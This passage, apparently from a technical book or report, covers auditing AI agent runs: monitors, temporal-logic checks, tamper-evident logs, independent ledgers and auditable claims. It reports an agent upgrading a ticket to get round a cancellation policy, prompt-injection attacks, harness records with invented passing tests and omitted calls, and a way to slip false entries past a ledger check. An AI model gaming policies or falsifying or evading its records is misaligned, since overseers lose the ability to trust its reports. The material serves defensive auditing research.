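In a similar case from the airline tests by He and colleagues, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation. GPT-5.4-mini, running without a safeguard, upgraded the ticket to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. The paper calls this a workaround that the policy does not permit. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the final database matched its own solution, so its designers apparently considered the upgrade acceptable. SOTERIA would have blocked the cancellation, but only because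 the agent had not checked whether the customer had already flown. None of the 24 airline specifications forbids upgrading a ticket in order to cancel it, so an agent that made the required checks could do the same under SOTERIA and still count as fully compliant.

The company could add the missing condition to the contract, for example that the website must still answer a test request. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) suggests keeping such limits in a separate "operating envelope" that several contracts can share. A run passes only if it reaches an acceptable outcome and stays within the envelope. Acceptable outcomes include handing the case to a person, so an agent that finds no safe fix can meet its contract without clearing the finding.

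Someone still has to think of any condition the contracts leave out. ElBendary proposes checking all contracts against each other before use, but this check would not flag switching off the web server unless a contract states that the server must run. Bhardwaj warns that a contract with a few shallow constraints can produce high scores and a false sense of security.

A rule that every service must keep running would be too strict, because baselines often require the removal of services such as Telnet, an old remote login program without encryption. The company therefore needs a list of the services each server exists to provide, with a test for each service. It could also require a person to approve any fix that stops a service, unless the baseline requires its removal.

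## Checking a finished run against the policy

After a run ends, an auditor can use the trace to answer questions that can't be answered while the agent is working, such as whether a rescan followed every fix. This section assumes that the trace is accurate and complete, which in practice depends on who wrote it. Even then, a program has to express the policy in a formal language, match the events in the trace to the policy's terms, and compare the trace with the policy.

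### AudAgent: labels and automata

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) checks whether an agent handles personal data the way its provider promises in its privacy policy. It reads the traffic between the agent, its model and its tools while the agent works, and can block a forbidden transfer. The check needs only a list of events, so it would work just as well on a finished trace.

AudAgent first turns the policy into entries with five parts: a type of data, how the agent collects it, what the agent uses it for, who else receives it, and how long the company keeps it. Four language models extract these entries separately, and AudAgent keeps those that at least three models found. If each of M models judges an entry correctly with probability α, and m of them include it, the probability that it belongs in the policy is

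1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M))

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, the formula gives 0.94. It assumes that the models make mistakes independently, which Zheng and colleagues admit is an idealisation. Voting can also discard a correct entry. For example, only DeepSeek's model noticed that the retention section of OpenAI's policy has a separate category for temporary chats.

A second step reduces the entries to a few fixed values. Collection becomes "direct" or "indirect", and purpose becomes "relevant" or "irrelevant". OpenAI's policy contains three retention periods, but this step keeps only an unlimited one. An audit against the simplified policy could therefore never find that somebody kept data too long.

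Next, AudAgent labels the data in the trace. It uses Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft, to search each message for personal data such as names and phone numbers. Suppose a user types in an email address and the agent sends a welcome message to it through Gmail three seconds later. Presidio detects the address, and AudAgent adds the labels "direct", "relevant", "Gmail" and "3 seconds" from the context. AudAgent counts data as relevant if it appears again later in the task. It can therefore detect data that the agent collected and never used, but it counts any use as relevant.

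For each type of data in the policy, AudAgent builds an automaton. One example uses the policy of the agent platform AutoGPT, with an assumed retention period of 30 days. The automaton for email addresses allows these moves:

```
found     -> collected   if the user supplied it directly
collected -> used        if relevant and within 30 days
used      -> disclosed   if sent to Google Workspace within 30 days
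```

AudAgent accepts an address if its automaton ends in a permitted state. If the agent sends the address to an advertising company, the automaton has no matching move, and AudAgent reports a violation. AudAgent also rejects sensitive data that has no entry in the policy, as a closed-world policy would. A hierarchy of terms links the labels to the policy's wording, so an entry for "contact information" covers email addresses.

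Zheng and colleagues prove that this last step is sound and complete. For a labelled item x and a policy P,

the automaton accepts x ⇔ x complies with P

Soundness is the direction from left to right, and completeness is the reverse. The theorem assumes that the policy has the simplified form and that the hierarchies of terms are accurate. It applies only to labelled items. To conclude that the whole run complied, an auditor must also assume that AudAgent found all the sensitive data the policy covers and labelled it correctly.

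The paper's own measurements contradict this assumption. Zheng and colleagues compared AudAgent's labels with the correct ones on 100 texts from each of two test sets:

| Test set | Labels that were correct (precision) | Personal data found (recall) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 86% | 75% | 0.80 |
| Presidio-research | 64% | 52% | 0.57 |

AudAgent missed a quarter of the personal data in one set and almost half in the other. Data it misses never reaches an automaton, so AudAgent cannot report a violation involving that data. If a run contains five pieces of personal data and AudAgent finds each with probability 0.75, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all five is 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

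The remaining tests are demonstrations. In one, a user asks an agent to look up a friend named Bob but forbids it to pass personal email addresses to outside tools. The agent includes Bob's address in a web search, and AudAgent flags the transfer. In another, users ask four agents to save a US Social Security number to their notes, but the file-saving tool actually runs a web search. GPT-4o refused, DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation, and Claude and Gemini complied. The models could not have known what the tool really did, so the test supports using a check outside the model more than it measures the models' caution. AudAgent has a built-in ban on collecting or disclosing such numbers, and it blocked the transfers. It added between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds to a task. Zheng and colleagues did not measure what share of violations it catches in complete runs.

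Labelling should be easier for the hardening agent, because most of its events are calls to tools with known names. Only its shell commands would still need sorting into fixes and other commands.

### One hour as a formula

AudAgent's automata follow one piece of data at a time. R6 connects a failure with a later report about the same server and limits the time between them. *Metric first-order temporal logic* can express this. "First-order" means that its formulas can contain variables and the words "every" and "some", "temporal" that they can refer to earlier and later events, and "metric" that they can include time limits in numbers. It has three especially useful operators:

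- ONCE[a,b] φ means that φ was true at some point between a and b time units ago.
- EVENTUALLY[a,b] φ means that φ will be true at some point between a and b time units from now.
- φ SINCE ψ means that ψ was true at some earlier point and φ has been true ever since.

A rule that uses SINCE can require that nothing has changed on a server since its latest snapshot. None of Agent-C's five predicates can express this requirement.

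Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks logs against such formulas. Its algorithm goes back to *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* by Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008). With time in minutes, and on the assumption that an incident lasts until morning once the company has declared it, R6 requires the following at every point in the trace and for every server s:

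failed(s) → ONCE incident ∨ EVENTUALLY[0,60] (report(s) ∨ incident)

MonPoly searches for violations, so the auditor gives it the opposite:

```
failed(s)
  AND NOT (ONCE incident())
  AND NOT (EVENTUALLY[0,60] incident())
  AND NOT (EVENTUALLY[0,60] report(s))
```

Any server that makes all four lines true is a violation. Here is a trace with six events:

| Time | Event | Consequence under R6 |
|---|---|---|
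| 02:10 | Rollback fails on web-07 | Report due by 03:10 |
| 02:14 | Agent reports web-07 | Duty met |
| 02:40 | Rollback fails on web-12 | Report due by 03:40 |
| 03:20 | Rollback fails on web-19 | Report due by 04:20 |
| 03:55 | Agent reports web-12 | Fifteen minutes late |
| 04:05 | Company declares an incident | Duty for web-19 waived |

For web-07, the last line of the formula is false because the agent sent a report within the hour. For web-19, the third line is false because the company declared an incident within the hour. For web-12, there was no earlier incident, and there was no incident or report about that server between 02:40 and 03:40. All four lines are therefore true for web-12, and MonPoly reports one violation, for web-12 at 02:40.

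MonPoly can't reach this verdict at 03:40, because it gets the time only from the events it reads. It has to wait for an event with a later timestamp, which comes at 03:55. The delay doesn't matter in an audit, but it is another reason to have a separate timer for R6 during the night.

By default, MonPoly assumes that nothing happens after the last entry in the log. If somebody exports the log at 04:00, MonPoly also reports a violation for web-19, although the agent still has twenty minutes left. The auditor can switch this assumption off.

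MonPoly requires an upper time limit on EVENTUALLY, so it rejects "every fix is eventually followed by a rescan". For a finished run, the auditor can set a limit longer than the log. MonPoly also rejects formulas that can have infinitely many violations. For example, a company may require a manager to approve each report within six days. If nobody approves a report, a carelessly written formula counts a separate violation for every possible manager's name. The author has to rewrite it to check only whether any manager approved the report. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) notes that the reason for such a rejection can be hard to find. The paper's own rules are simple ones that, like R6, require a response to an earlier event, and they caused no trouble.

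The log of a night's work on 40 servers is unlikely to be too large to check. In a study with Google, MonPoly checked logs with more than 26 billion events by splitting them into slices and processing each slice separately. An auditor may also ask whether the checking program itself has bugs. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove a monitor for this logic correct. They also compared its results with those of other tools and found discrepancies. WhyMon, the tool in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, explains each verdict, and a separate verified program can check the explanation.

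### Monitors on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this kind of audit on recorded runs from three benchmarks. These were AgentDojo, with runs by GPT-4o; STAC, a set of attacks made up of calls that look harmless one by one; and R-Judge, a set of agent records that its makers labelled safe or unsafe. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

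| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

STAC contains only attacks, so it cannot be used to measure a false alarm rate. Most unsafe records in R-Judge are unsafe because of the content of their text, such as bad advice, which rules about actions cannot detect.

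Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to the AgentDojo result. In that benchmark, the user gives one instruction at the start and sends nothing after it, so the user can't approve any later action. The rules therefore flag every risky action, and a list of keywords would have done the same. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work also consists of payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

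Rules that use the history did better. One of them flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this rule lowered false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 harmless banking runs, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients lowered false alarms from 7 to 5 of 46 harmless runs and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. Both sets of harmless runs are small. When Kekatos and colleagues pooled the runs of all the recorded models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs.

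Such rules depend on what the trace contains, and even an accurate, complete trace may include an email from an outsider whose contents are false. Kekatos and colleagues found that an attacker who can influence this content may get the payee rule to treat an unfamiliar account as a known one. They then changed the rule to accept facts only from lookups that the agent itself had requested. This stopped the attacks they had tried, without changing detection or false alarms. The two versions gave identical results on traces without such manipulation, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness.

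Matching events to rules also caused errors. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names, which agreed with manual classification for 47 of 54 tools. An early version searched for approvals using the letters "ack", which also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a related mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. On STAC, the number of attacks flagged was the same for all three monitors tested: MonPoly, its formally verified version and an independently developed tool.

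None of the three benchmarks records real timestamps, so they can't be used to test R6. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to show that the time limits work. In one, the same data export passes the check 12 hours after the user consents but fails it after 48 hours. They propose that every event in a trace have twelve fields, including a timestamp, the identifier of any approval, and the state before and after the action. For the hardening agent, the before and after states could show whether a fix met R5. But a field for approvals doesn't help if the agent never asks for one. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer takes part throughout, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain permission from the customer before a change. In STAC, only 0.6% contain an approval before the harmful step.

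### What an incomplete log can settle

If a report is not in the log, MonPoly assumes that the agent never sent it, which is safe only if the log is complete. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) does not assume a complete log. It deals with organisations such as hospitals, which must comply with HIPAA, a US law that protects health information. In its method, each basic statement is true, false or unknown according to the log. A statement may be unknown because it concerns the future, another system recorded it, the log has a gap, or only a person can judge it.

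Their algorithm, called *reduce*, takes a log L and a policy φ, settles what it can, and returns the remainder ψ:

reduce(L, φ) = ψ

Garg and colleagues prove that for every later log L′ that adds information to L,

L′ satisfies φ ⇔ L′ satisfies ψ

The auditor can therefore put the original policy aside and continue with the remainder, which contains only statements that L leaves unknown. The algorithm provably always finishes, even though a rule about "every message" covers infinitely many possible messages. This is because each rule must name a condition that picks out a finite number of cases from the log, such as the messages that somebody actually sent.

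Suppose the auditor applies this to the six-event trace at 03:30, when the log contains only the first four events. The duty for web-07 is settled, and the remainder is:

- a report about web-12, or an incident, by 03:40
- a report about web-19, or an incident, by 04:20
- R6 for any failure that is not yet in the log

At 04:00, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the remainder. If the log is complete up to that time, the first item is now false and the agent has broken R6. If the log may have gaps, the item stays open, because a report from before 03:40 could still appear in the mail server's log. The item for web-19 stays open either way, whereas MonPoly with its default setting would have reported a violation.

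Some questions need a person to answer them, however long the auditor waits. In an example from the paper, a patient named Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. The records department must answer as soon as feasible and within 30 days. On day 11, Bob from that department sends her a message. The program can confirm the date and Bob's role, but a person must judge whether the message contains Alice's record and whether an earlier answer was feasible. R6 can raise a similar question. The log may show that the agent sent the security officer a message at 02:14, but somebody may have to read the message to see whether it mentions the failed rollback.

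Garg and colleagues estimated how much work this would leave for people under HIPAA. The 84 clauses about passing on health information contain 881 basic statements, of which 578 need human judgement unless messages follow standard formats. With those formats, a program could decide 402 of the 578, leaving 176, or 20% of the total. It could then decide every statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24, but none in 6 others. These figures count statements in the law and don't account for some clauses applying far more often than others. The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), adds an implementation and an evaluation.

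With the standard formats, the sender would tag each message with the kind of information it contains, and the program would check the tag instead of the contents. If Bob tagged an empty message as Alice's medical record, the program would count the record as delivered to her.

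## Who wrote the record: seals and the Hearsay experiment

The checks on finished runs rely on the trace being accurate, although the harness usually writes it. The usual protection is a seal, and some kinds of seal detect more than others.

### Three entries under seal

Suppose the hardening agent's log for web-07 has three entries. A *hash chain* computes a hash from each entry together with the hash before it:

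```
e1  02:05  snapshot taken         h1 = H(start, e1)
e2  02:08  root-login fixed       h2 = H(h1, e2)
e3  02:11  rescan, finding gone   h3 = H(h2, e3)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If somebody later edits e2, it no longer matches h2. But anyone can compute hashes, so a forger could also replace h2 and h3 to make the chain verify again. Checking the chain also wouldn't detect the removal of e3 and h3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

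A *signature* makes forgery harder. The log's writer signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger who changes the log can't validly sign the new hashes without the secret key. But the harness usually holds that key, so it can rewrite its own log and sign it again.

A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

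root = H( H( H(e1), H(e2) ), H(e3) )

To prove that e2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor e2, H(e1) and H(e3). The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the known root. The auditor can check this *inclusion proof* without seeing e1 or e3. The proof stays short in a large log because each level of the tree adds only one hash. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. A similar *consistency proof* shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of the current one.

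All of this protects the log much better if another party holds a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash or root. If the auditor receives h3 at 02:11, nobody can change or remove any of the three entries afterwards without causing a mismatch.

| What happens | Hash chain | Chain signed by the harness | Checkpoint held by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits e2 and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
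| An outsider edits e2 and recomputes the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The harness rewrites e2 and signs again | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Somebody removes e3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The harness never records a second fix | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The harness records a rescan that never ran | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested several of these cases on a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an event at each of ten positions. The hash chain revealed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event, which has no successor. Merkle roots, computed for every hundred events, revealed all ten changes. They also created a second, contradictory version of the log. Each version was internally consistent, so only a checkpoint on a public blockchain exposed the second one.

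Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that making such a checkpoint every hundred events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee blockchain. At one event per second, an attacker who takes over the machine can then rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of the record.

Seals do not help with the last two rows of the table. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder is not guaranteed to receive every event, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that sealing the audited party's own entries cannot establish coverage.

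### Valid seals on false records

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from a harness's record. The study came out in September 2026, with further runs added in November. It calls a record *hearsay* when only its own writer vouches for it, after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

The study first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept a log that the harness only adds to, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the other partial credit. People rechecked some of the audit's other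 findings, but not this one.

The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a claim, which the model never wrote, that all tests had passed after the change. All 28 records passed hash-chain verification.

Records can also be wrong without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejects calls with arguments it doesn't recognise, again without saving the reply or the rejection. When unmodified SWE-agent ran with GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 records were missing tool calls. In total, 37 of the 412 calls were missing.

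SWE-agent never ran the calls it rejected, so they changed nothing. The gap is still a problem for an auditor who wants to know what the model attempted, as with the calls that Agent-C discards. It was largely specific to SWE-agent, which produced nearly all of the 33 records that Dai and colleagues found would mislead a reader, out of 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses. But nothing in the misleading records distinguishes them from the others.

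### What readers noticed

The main experiment used five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate faults from real incidents, and six come from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The experiment included 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. Each run lasted at most seven minutes.

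Three models and a panel of volunteers then read records of the Claude runs. They had to name the fault the agent was working on and, in a separate task, decide whether somebody had altered the record. For the second task, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, rewriting one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or adding one for an event that never happened.

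| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged unaltered originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the originals. Subtracting each detector's false-alarm rate from its detection rate leaves Gemini and Claude tied at 43.5 percentage points, with DeepSeek at 29 and the people at 27. An auditor with many honest records would prefer Claude, which caught about half of the alterations and rarely raised a false alarm.

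These rates apply to careful alterations, and cruder changes would be easier to notice. The researchers revised their method five times, until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side.

Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful, and neither could recognise a missing reply. Claude called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, a difference too small to be useful. DeepSeek flagged honest records more often than those with a missing reply. Claude caught the invented sentence every time, probably because the record contained no test output to support it. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 records with that sentence, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones. A stronger model might catch more false additions, but it would still struggle to detect a missing reply that left no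 trace.

The readers also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label how well supported each passage was. A program then determined who had written each passage and counted it as corroborated unless it was in the agent's own words, so even tool output that the harness had recorded counted. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 69% were. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written. If a company has a model review the hardening agent's trace, the model may therefore cite the agent's closing message as proof that a fix worked.

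### A ledger outside the harness

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an independent record, which they call a ledger. A harness has to contact the model, start processes and change files, and software outside the harness records this activity. A proxy saves every request to the model and every reply. The sandbox, an isolated environment in which the harness runs, logs each process, its exit code and each changed file. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy and could not write to the proxy's part of the ledger.

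Ordinary code then compares the two accounts in both directions:

- Anything in the ledger but not in the harness's record is an omission.
- Anything in the harness's record but not in the ledger is an invented or rewritten entry.

The comparison needs a short set of rules for each record format, partly to exempt text that the harness legitimately adds. The table shows how many alterations it reported when it saw one record at a time, as an auditor would:

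| Runs | Omissions | Rewrites | Inventions | All | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The last column counts false alarms for invented or rewritten entries. The search for omissions also reported some unaltered records, including 15 of the first 84, but SWE-agent had in fact left calls out of those records. The search missed four other SWE-agent records that lacked calls.

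The GPT-5.5 results are the most convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs. For the DeepSeek runs, they added some exemptions after reading the records. Without those exemptions, the comparison would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The second row of the table uses a corrected count because the original scoring script could not read opencode's database format and found only three of its eight omissions.

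Dai and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger and had it try to get false entries past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the run succeeded, because the comparison only checked whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A one-line repair allowed each ledger entry to support only one entry in the record, and all 50 attempts in a second round failed. The repaired version raised two false alarms on 21 of cline's unaltered records, while the original had raised none.

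A harness may also give the model false results. In 11 runs, the harness changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the false results entered both the record and the proxy's log. The test process's exit code still showed the failure, and checking the exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs.

The ledger has gaps. The comparison does not cover the instructions that the harness writes for the model. If a run ends before the harness sends the last tool output back to the model, that output never passes through the proxy, and the sandbox logs only the exit code. One of the two alterations missed in the first row was of this kind, a change from "failed" to "passed" in the final output. In the hardening job, that output could be the last rescan of the night.

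Whoever runs the sandbox could rewrite the ledger. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the ledger with the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the first 84 runs, and the two matched exactly. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. The experiments also cover only short programming tasks in a sandbox run by one team.

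The overhead is modest. The proxy added about one millisecond to a model call. The ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. The comparison needs only about 1.1 times the space.

### A fix missing from the agent's log

For the hardening agent, a second account already exists, because Linux can log the commands and file changes on each server. Here are the two accounts for web-07:

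| Time | Agent's log | Web-07's own log |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | Snapshot for root-login | – |
| 02:08 | Fix root-login | SSH configuration changed |
| 02:09 | – | File-sharing service switched off |
| 02:11 | Rescan for root-login, finding gone | Scanner started |

If the initial scan is also on record, the agent's log complies with R4, and a program that checks only this log finds no violation. But the server's log shows a second fix at 02:09, for which the agent took no snapshot. Similarly, if the server's log had no scanner process at 02:11, the auditor would have reason to think the rescan never happened.

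The snapshot is missing from the server's log only because it takes place on the machine that hosts the virtual server, so the auditor needs that machine's log as well. An administrator or an automatic update may have made the change at 02:09, so the agent should have an account that nobody else uses. A log of the model's replies would further narrow down the cause of the change. If the model requested it, the harness left the call out of its record; otherwise, the harness or some other program made the change.

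Web-07's log is only independent if the agent can't alter it, and the agent has administrator rights on web-07. Zhang's recorder, which runs as a trusted program on the same machine as the agent, explicitly offers no protection against someone with those rights. A rollback also loses log entries by accident, since restoring the 02:05 snapshot returns the log to its 02:05 state and erases the evidence of both fixes. The server therefore has to send each log entry to another machine immediately.

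Entries may still get lost on the way. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that recorders outside the agent number the entries on every channel they watch. If entry 4,113 is followed by entry 4,115, the auditor knows that one is missing, though not what it contained. This works only for monitored channels, because a command sent over an unmonitored connection gets no number and so leaves no gap.

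### Receipts from the service that acts

A company can't put a sandbox around every outside service its agent uses. Figuera's protocol Sello, described in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), has each service write its own record of what the agent asked it to do. It works like this:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the public key of its owner.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
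3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs it with its own secret key and submits it to a public log.
4. The owner later searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

The agent and its harness never hold the service's key, so they can't forge or change a receipt. For R6, a receipt from the security officer's mail system would be much better evidence than the agent's statement that it sent a report. Receipts from web-07 would be weaker, because an agent with administrator rights could read the server's signing key.

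A receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking it about 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to submit it to a public log. At that speed, an auditor could check 100,000 receipts in about half a minute.

Sello's main obstacle is that services have to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Sello also can't show agent actions that don't involve a call to a participating service. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. The public log can also withhold receipts from the owner, because an inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log but not that the owner has received every receipt. Figuera suggests submitting each receipt to several independent logs.

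To avoid delays, Figuera recommends that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. If the service crashes in between, the action may have happened with no receipt in the log.

### Decisions stored before the answer

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) addresses this kind of gap for a monitor's decisions. Suppose the monitor allows a fix and answers the agent before saving its decision. If the power fails between the two steps, the agent may apply the fix although no record of the permission survives. To rule this out, the monitor must save the decision and wait until the computer confirms that the data is on disk, not just in memory, before it answers.

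Beshane's prototype lets the operator choose whether to wait for each decision to be saved to disk. It returns a signed receipt with every decision, showing whether the decision was already on disk. With four parallel workers, waiting for the disk reduced throughput from 27,193 to about 242 requests per second and raised the median response time from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. More workers did not help, because the prototype saves decisions one at a time to keep them in order.

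*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested whether this rule holds when parts of a system fail. The system, Oathpost, saves each decision in a hash chain before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected its parts in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the chain exactly once. In a comparison test, Shaw set the database to confirm each save before the data was on disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and the shortened chains still passed verification.

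Shaw's tests also show why a stored decision doesn't prove an action took place. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An auditor who counted each stored permission as a completed fix would include fixes that never happened.

The rule limits speed here too. On a laptop, one customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays. That is ample for a hardening agent, whose model needs seconds to write each call. A more practical concern is that when the monitor returns an error, Oathpost's client software lets the call go ahead by default and notes the gap. For the hardening agent, the company should switch to the stricter setting, which refuses the call.

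The two designs compare as follows:

| | Sello's receipts | Stored decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The service that receives the call | The company's own monitor |
| What the record supports | The service received this request and returned this result | The monitor allowed or refused this request |
| What it can miss | Actions outside participating services | Actions that bypass the monitor |
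| Main cost per call | About 0.45 ms of computation | About 16 ms in Beshane's test, mostly waiting for the disk |

Stored decisions are easier to introduce because the company needs nobody else's cooperation. They are also less independent, since whoever holds the monitor's key can sign a different history. Beshane notes that exposing a different history requires an outside party or clients who compare their copies.

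A company that has both the monitor's decisions and the receipts can match them by the hash of the request. A receipt with no matching decision points to an action that bypassed the monitor. A permission with no matching receipt is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have made the call or the receipt may have been lost.

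## From records to a verdict: auditable claims and the law

Suppose a customer asks the company whether its hardening agents follow R2, which bars an agent from certifying its own fix. The company replies that no agent ever certifies its own work. It has the agents' logs, the servers' logs and a register of certifications, but an auditor can't yet tell whether these records prove the claim, because the company hasn't said which months the claim covers, what counts as a different agent, or which record takes precedence if two disagree.

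According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim is *auditable* once four things are fixed, before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of these. The idea comes from professional auditing, where the international standard ISAE 3000 requires auditors to ask, before they accept a job, whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. Fixing the decision rule early also prevents either side from choosing a convenient one after seeing the records.

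A claim that every action in a period obeyed a policy can receive one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish a violation. It is *supported* if they establish that no action is missing and that every action obeyed the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Two histories with the same records

The central result is a lemma about what records can decide. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Let R(w) be the records that a history w leaves behind. Then for any two histories w₁ and w₂,

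R(w₁) = R(w₂), claim true in w₁ and false in w₂ ⇒ a sound rule returns "undecidable" for both

The rule uses only the records, which are the same for both histories, so it gives both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong for w₁, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

For example, agent-1 repairs the SSH settings on web-07 and agent-2 certifies the repair. In a second history, agent-2 also edits the settings before certifying them, and its harness leaves the edit out of the log. Only the second history breaks R2, but the agents' logs are identical in both, so even a more capable model could not tell the two apart from the logs.

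The proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave actions out but never invents any. They also assume that independent writers are beyond its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. The assumption about invention is generous, since the harness in the Hearsay experiment invented a passing test. But dropping it only adds possible histories, so whatever was undecidable stays undecidable. The assumption about independent writers is harder to drop, because if agent-2 can edit the servers' logs, they are no better as evidence than its own.

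### What support requires

The lemma leads to three conditions for a verdict of "supported", each of which rules out a different kind of second history.

*Coverage.* Suppose an agent could always have committed one more violation without changing any independent record. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, an extra violation that the agent leaves out of its log would make it false without changing any record, so by the lemma no sound rule can return "supported". The auditor therefore needs independent records that would have shown the extra violation.

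Financial auditors already ask separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Comparing the agent's log with an independent record in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger, addresses both questions.

*Approval of the exact action.* In the chapter's main example, a firm states that a person approves every external email from its document agent. Under its policy, before the agent sends an email with an attachment, a person must approve a permission, called a *grant*, on a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. On 6 March the agent emails a file to an outside press address. The agent's log records a user confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorization server has no grant for the email. If that server's log is complete, the email contradicts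 the firm's claim. The chat confirmation shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click under someone's account.

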